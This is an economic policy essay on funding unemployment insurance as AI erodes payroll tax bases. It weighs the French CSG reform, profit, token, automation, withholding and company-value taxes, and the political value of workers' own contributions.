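The institute wants general revenue to pay for benefits during recessions, because the spending also helps businesses and workers who never claim. In *Unleashing UI's Potential to Counter Recessions*, McDermott (2021) suggests a surtax on higher incomes or a progressive consumption tax as alternatives to a higher ceiling. France has gone further and permanently replaced one side of its payroll contribution.

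Until the end of 2017, French employees paid 2.4% of their wages towards unemployment insurance. The government cut this to 0.95% in January 2018 and abolished it that October. It also dropped a health contribution of 0.75%. To pay for both, it raised the *contribution sociale généralisée* (CSG), a levy on most kinds of income, by 1.7 percentage points in January 2018. The rate rose from 7.5% to 9.2% on earnings, from 6.6% to 8.3% on most pensions, and from 8.2% to 9.9% on investment income. Employers kept paying their own contribution.

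An employee on Ines's wage of 800 a week saved 25.20 in contributions and paid about 13.60 more in CSG, a net gain of nearly 12. A pensioner on 400 a week paid 6.80 more towards a reform that mostly benefited people in work. Pensioners objected, and the increase became a grievance in the yellow-vest protests of late 2018. From January 2019 the government restored the 6.6% rate for many middle-income pensioners.

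France's general social contribution (CSG) is a levy on earnings, pensions and investment income. It is hard to avoid, because employers, pension funds and banks deduct most of it before paying people. Since 2019, the unemployment fund has received 1.47 points of the CSG on earnings. This extends the fund's base to civil servants, the self-employed and pay above the old ceiling, but not to investment income. If AI shifted income from wages to capital, the extra CSG would go to other parts of the social security system. A designer who copies the French reform to protect a fund from automation should give it a share of the whole levy, including the part on investment income.

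A tax on consumer spending, such as value-added tax (VAT), would also collect from people who live on profits, pensions or savings. However, it takes a larger share of poor households' income, and claimants would help pay for their own benefit through the tax on what they buy.

### Profits and capital

If AI raises profits at the expense of wages, a tax on profits could help replace the lost payroll contributions. However, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that the leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The profits are going to companies that sell computing power, chips and AI products. Five of these (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Microsoft's effective tax rate was 2.4% and Amazon's was 1.4%, compared with an official rate of 21%.

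Recovering the whole $75 billion would fill 23% of the gap. The companies will owe part of that money later, because faster write-offs for new equipment mostly postpone tax.

The 8% rate in the table is too optimistic, because profits in the national accounts are much larger than the profits companies pay tax on. The federal corporate tax raised about $450 billion in fiscal year 2025. Getting another $325 billion from the same taxable profits would require raising the rate from 21% to about 36%, which would give companies more reason to book profits in other countries.

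Profits also fall sharply in recessions. Federal corporate tax receipts fell from $370 billion in fiscal year 2007 to $138 billion in 2009, while unemployment roughly doubled. An unemployment fund that relied on corporate taxes would lose most of its income just as claims surged, so it would need a much larger reserve than a payroll fund.

Faivre and Cen consider taxing only profits that come from AI, perhaps by requiring companies to put their AI work in a separate subsidiary. That might work for a company that sells AI. But Ines's old employer sells insurance, and nobody can say exactly how much of its profit comes from the claims software rather than from higher premiums or a year with few storms.

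Groups that usually disagree about tax have reached similar conclusions on this point. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution want to reform capital taxation generally, because a special AI tax would do much less than its supporters hope. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a progressive group, would tax capital gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs. The Tax Foundation, which usually favours lower business taxes, also thinks that taxing profits captures the gains from AI better than removing write-offs for data centres.

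Taxing capital gains matters here because founders and investors can become very rich from an AI company that makes no profit. American law generally taxes their gains only when they sell their shares, and heirs can escape tax on gains that built up before the owner died.

### Taxing the use of AI

Several American politicians would rather tax AI directly. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced in August, would tax large AI companies on their tokens, the small units of text that language models process. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a company would owe 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever was higher. Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as it rises further.

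Supporters of a charge on tokens argue in The American Prospect that tokens are easy to measure, because AI companies already count them to bill their largest customers. Critics reply that a token is only an accounting unit, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists their objections. Companies design the software that divides text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. The price of a token has also been falling about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge per token could soon exceed the price.

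Casar's bill avoids most of this by taxing either a percentage of the tokens' value or the company's revenue, whichever produces the higher charge. Casar, quoted by TaxProf Blog, says this stops companies from gaming the definition of a token. In practice, it looks much more like a revenue tax than a token tax. If a company's tokens are worth what customers pay for them, the revenue charge is higher. The token charge is higher only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as they might be for a company that gives away a lot of free use.

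Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no seller to tax. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) explains that the company running the model would pay if it used the model to cut workforce costs. This again raises the question of whether AI caused a job loss, which tax officials would have to answer.

The larger problem for an unemployment fund is that the tax raises little per lost job. Suppose the software that replaced Ines costs her former employer 4,000 a year. The fund collected 832 a year from her wage of 41,600, but a 3% tax on the software would raise only 120. The rate would have to be about 21% just to replace her contributions, before paying any of her benefit. A company normally replaces a worker only if the software costs less than she did, so the new spending is smaller than the wages lost. AI use that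 replaces nobody also adds to the tax base, and could eventually make up most of it.

The bill's revenue would pay for a jobs programme in house building, infrastructure and care, and none of it would go to unemployment benefits. A separate bill from Senator Mark Kelly comes closer to an unemployment fund. It would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies and use some of the money for higher unemployment benefits, according to *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026).

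Faivre and Cen consider a payroll tax the most natural way, in principle, to charge for an AI system as if it were an employee, because automation erodes payroll taxes. But they can't find a good measure of an AI worker's "pay", since the same program might do the work of fifty claims handlers one night and be idle the next morning. A tax on purchased AI services is easier to calculate, but it gives large companies a reason to build their own. Faivre and Cen suggest combining it with a tax on data centres, which would also cover AI that a company runs for itself.

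Data centres' electricity use is easy to meter, but taxing it would raise relatively little money. Leddy reports that Representative Andrea Salinas's proposed tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $1.76 billion a year. Filling the $325 billion gap with this tax would take a rate of about $1.85 per kilowatt-hour, many times the price of the electricity. Senator Wyden would instead tax data-centre operators' receipts and give priority to helping people harmed by AI. According to the Senate Finance Committee, he released proposals on data centres in October together with his draft bill on unemployment benefits.

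### A tax on automated jobs

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues for taxing automation because competing companies automate more than is in their own interest. This argument has little to do with raising revenue.

In a hypothetical town, seven companies employ everyone and sell people much of what they buy. Each worker earns 800 a week, and AI can do the same work for 240, so replacing one worker saves 560. A replaced worker recovers 30% of her lost pay through a new job or benefits. She would have spent half of the remaining 560 at the seven companies, so their sales fall by 280 a week. The company that replaced her loses only a seventh of that, or 40, and the other six lose 240 between them.

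Automating the job gains the company 520 a week, but it gains the seven companies together only 280. Each further job is harder to automate, so every company keeps automating until the extra difficulty costs it 520, although they would all be better off stopping at 280. If this cost rises steadily, they automate nearly twice as many jobs as they would if they could agree on a limit. No company gains by holding back alone, because it would still lose sales when the others automated.

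The remedy is to charge each company for the loss it imposes on the others. If *L* is the spending lost per automated job and *N* is the number of companies, the right tax is

*L × (1 − 1/N)*

which is 240 a week here. That is fifteen times what Ines's fund used to collect from her job. Unemployment benefit reduces the tax needed, because it keeps people spending. If benefits and new work replaced 60% of lost pay instead of 30%, *L* would fall to 160 and the tax to 137.

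In the model, a tax on profits does not correct this problem. If a company keeps 75% of its profit, the level of automation that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes it after tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see that as a weakness, but it is an advantage for an unemployment fund, which needs revenue and does not need to slow automation. Under an automation tax, the two aims conflict because the more the tax reduces automation, the less revenue it raises.

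The argument depends on nothing else replacing the lost spending. In the basic model, owners spend none of their gains at these companies. When the paper relaxes that assumption, the problem gets smaller. A central bank might also restore some spending by cutting interest rates, which the model leaves out. The case for the tax is therefore strongest when AI displaces people quickly, their benefits are low, and the gains go to people who save most of them.

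The tax would also be difficult to collect, because officials would have to know how many jobs each company had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, software purchases and compulsory reports, and they argue that even a rough tax would do some good. New York's layoff notices suggest that companies may not report automation honestly. Payroll records can show that a job has gone, but not what replaced it. A new company that has used software from the start has no lost jobs to report.

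### Objections to taxing machines

The usual objection to a tax on machines is that it slows productivity growth and leaves less income to share. It could even reduce the payroll base, because automation raises wages in the European model with plentiful capital. Supporters reply that tax law already favours machines. Bill Gates, whom Osmonbekov quotes, says the system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." An employer pays contributions on wages but not on software, and may be able to write off equipment at once.

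That reply supports equal treatment more than a special tax. Replacing Ines saves her company 16 a week in contributions, so a small charge could cancel that saving without making the software unattractive. Governments could also make companies write off equipment more slowly, which would avoid having to decide what counts as AI.

Any tax limited to AI is hard to define. A claims department might use a language model, a set of fixed rules and a spreadsheet, and a company could relabel one as another. A tax on a measurable quantity such as revenue or electricity is easier to define, but it also applies to activity that replaces no workers. Bray, a sceptic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, thinks consumers would end up paying an AI tax and would rather extend VAT to digital services it doesn't yet cover. The economist Lee Lockwood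 is more open to a token tax, and says a consumption tax could raise a lot if earnings fell sharply while spending stayed high.

Production could also move abroad. A tax on American data centres would make foreign ones more attractive, and a tax on American AI companies would favour foreign models. Taxing AI services where the customer is located, as VAT does for many digital services, largely avoids this problem. It wouldn't stop a company from moving its whole claims department to another country, but many companies can already do that to save on wages.

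Economists who support a robot tax may not want it to be permanent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which the best tax on robots falls to zero over time. The tax helps workers who chose their occupation before they knew machines would take it over. As these workers retire, they are replaced by younger workers who chose their occupations knowing what robots can do, so the reason for the tax disappears.

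An automation tax would therefore be better suited to covering a temporary cost, such as longer benefits for mid-career translators, than to running a fund permanently. But the tax may need to last longer with AI than with factory robots. Someone choosing an occupation in 2026 can hardly know what AI will do in 2036, and if each new generation of software unexpectedly displaces another group of workers, each group will need its own transition.

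### When the AI suppliers are foreign

Many countries will buy most of their AI from American or Chinese companies. Suppose Ines's company pays the 4,000 a year for its software to a foreign supplier. At first the company's profit rises by 37,600, the difference between her wage and the fee, and Ines's government can tax that increase. Once rival insurers buy the same software and cut their premiums, most of the extra profit disappears. The supplier still gets its 4,000, and Ines's government may collect no tax on it.

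Wossnig simulates an economy in this position, with Britain as the example. Corporate, robot and token taxes largely miss the fees that go abroad. A tax imposed where the money is earned does reach them, such as a digital services tax on sales to local customers or a withholding tax, which the customer deducts before paying the supplier. A 10% withholding tax on the fees for Ines's replacement would raise 400 a year, about half of her lost contributions, though a supplier with few competitors might raise its price. The simulation assumes these fees amount to about an eighth of national output, so its results are better for comparing taxes than for forecasting revenue.

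Tax treaties often limit withholding taxes, and the supplier's government may retaliate. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after the United States broke off trade talks over it. A smaller country that planned to fund unemployment benefits with such taxes would be relying on the supplier's government to tolerate them.

VAT avoids part of the problem of foreign-owned AI because it applies to the final product, whoever supplied the software behind it. Payroll contributions avoid the problem entirely, since wages in Bastani and colleagues' model don't depend on who owns the machines. Replacing a payroll charge with a tax on profits could therefore make a country's fund more vulnerable to foreign-owned AI.

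### Company shares and a job-loss trigger

Taxing companies on what they are worth would catch those, like the AI developers, whose value rises before they make a profit. Mills proposes passing such a tax now and collecting it only in a crisis. It would start if a "Job Disruption Index" stayed above 37 for six months. The index is

*(100 − E) + (U6 − U3) + 2 × (P − W) × E/100*

where *E* is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, *U3* is the ordinary unemployment rate, and *U6* is a wider rate that includes people who have stopped looking and people who can find only part-time work. *P* is the rise in prices over the year and *W* the rise in wages.

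Mills puts the index's normal level at 22. Each point above that would add 0.01 percentage points to a quarterly tax, so with the index at 37, companies would pay 0.15% of their value every three months, in shares or cash. If companies were worth $60 trillion in total, the tax would raise $360 billion a year, slightly more than the gap. The rate couldn't exceed 0.49% a quarter, and the tax might stop once the index fell back to about 33.

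A trigger makes the tax easier to pass, because companies pay nothing if the crisis never comes. But this trigger is set very high. Mills estimates that the index would have peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis, too low to start the tax. The index would reach only 34.6 if the share of people with jobs fell from 80% to 70%, the gap between the two unemployment rates grew from 3 points to 6, and wages still rose 1 point faster than prices. An unemployment fund would be badly short of money by then and would have to borrow until the index rose high enough to start the tax.

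Another flaw in the formula is that its wage part measures how fast wages are falling behind prices, whereas the other parts measure how many people lack work. If real wages dropped by 10% in one year and stayed there, the index would jump by about 16 points and then fall back the next year, even though wages hadn't recovered. A fund would do better with a trigger based on its own balancing point or on the share of claimants who run out of benefit.

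The tax would include private companies, since public ones could otherwise go private to escape it. Officials would then have to value millions of businesses whose shares have no market price. Companies might move abroad, which Mills would discourage with an exit tax or an international agreement. Share prices can also crash when unemployment rises. They would hold up if AI made companies more profitable by replacing workers, but not if the job losses came from a collapse in AI investment.

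Senator Bernie Sanders would act sooner and take much more from fewer companies. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. It would require them to separate their AI businesses from the rest, and a public fund would hold the shares and could not sell them, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. The fund could pay out 5% of the shares' average value each year, which Sanders estimates at about $1,000 per person initially. Paying that to some 340 million people would require shares worth about $6.8 trillion. The money is supposed to come from dividends, which unprofitable companies seldom pay.

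### What a worker's own contribution is worth

Nearly all of these taxes would weaken the link between what a worker pays in and what she can draw. Defenders of contributions think this link gives people a right to their benefits, protects the scheme politically and keeps spending under control.

Franklin Roosevelt defended payroll contributions on political grounds. According to his adviser Luther Gulick, he said in 1941 that they gave people a legal, moral and political right to their pensions and unemployment benefits, and that with those taxes in place, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program."

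The legal part of that claim turned out to be weak. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled that a man who had paid Social Security taxes for 19 years had no property right to his pension. Congress could take the pension away, and had done so because the government had deported him for past membership of the Communist Party.

The link between contributions and benefits was also only partly real from the start. Under the 1911 Act, contributions covered well under half of the benefit they entitled workers to. Parliament later paid benefits to people who had not contributed and cut them for people who had. Most American workers pay no unemployment contribution themselves, and hardly any see their employer's contribution on a payslip.

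Still, a partly fictional right to benefits can protect people if voters and politicians believe in it. There is good evidence for this from Britain in the 1930s slump, when recent contributions exempted some unemployed workers from the means test that others faced.

Contributions have limited spending inconsistently. They did not stop Britain's fund from borrowing £115 million. In the United States the limit has arguably been too strict, because states compete to keep employers' taxes low. After the 2008 recession, nine states cut how long people could draw benefits, some to as little as 12 weeks, according to the Economic Policy Institute. The institute considered charging workers directly, which might make them more aware of the scheme and feel that they own it. It rejected the idea, partly because minimum-wage workers would lose money and other people's wages might take years to adjust.

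Under the French reform, employees stopped paying their own unemployment insurance contribution, but their benefit still depends on how long they have worked and what they earned, with no means test. A scheme can therefore keep the earned right usually tied to workers' contributions without requiring those contributions, as long as the law requires a record of insured work.

The fund's money has been less secure than the workers' entitlement. In 2023 the French government decided to withhold about €12 billion over four years from the compensation it owed the fund for cutting employers' contributions, so that it could spend the money on training and employment services. Unions and employers, who manage the fund jointly, objected but could not stop it. The fund's dependence on the state probably made this easier, although governments have also taken money from funds that workers paid into.

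Benefits funded by a special AI tax could be even more exposed. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* warns that a stand-alone programme for AI job loss could be at risk whenever Congress had to renew it. The programme would also have few natural supporters, since most workers would have no record of paying in and the companies paying the tax would have strong reason to lobby against it.

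For a gap of 2.5% of payroll, the best plan is probably to raise the ceiling first, keep a visible contribution from workers, and cover the rest with a small levy on all kinds of income. AI taxes could add to that if spending on AI grows enough. The law should reserve a fixed share of the levy for the fund, so that a government would have to change the law openly to spend the money on anything else.
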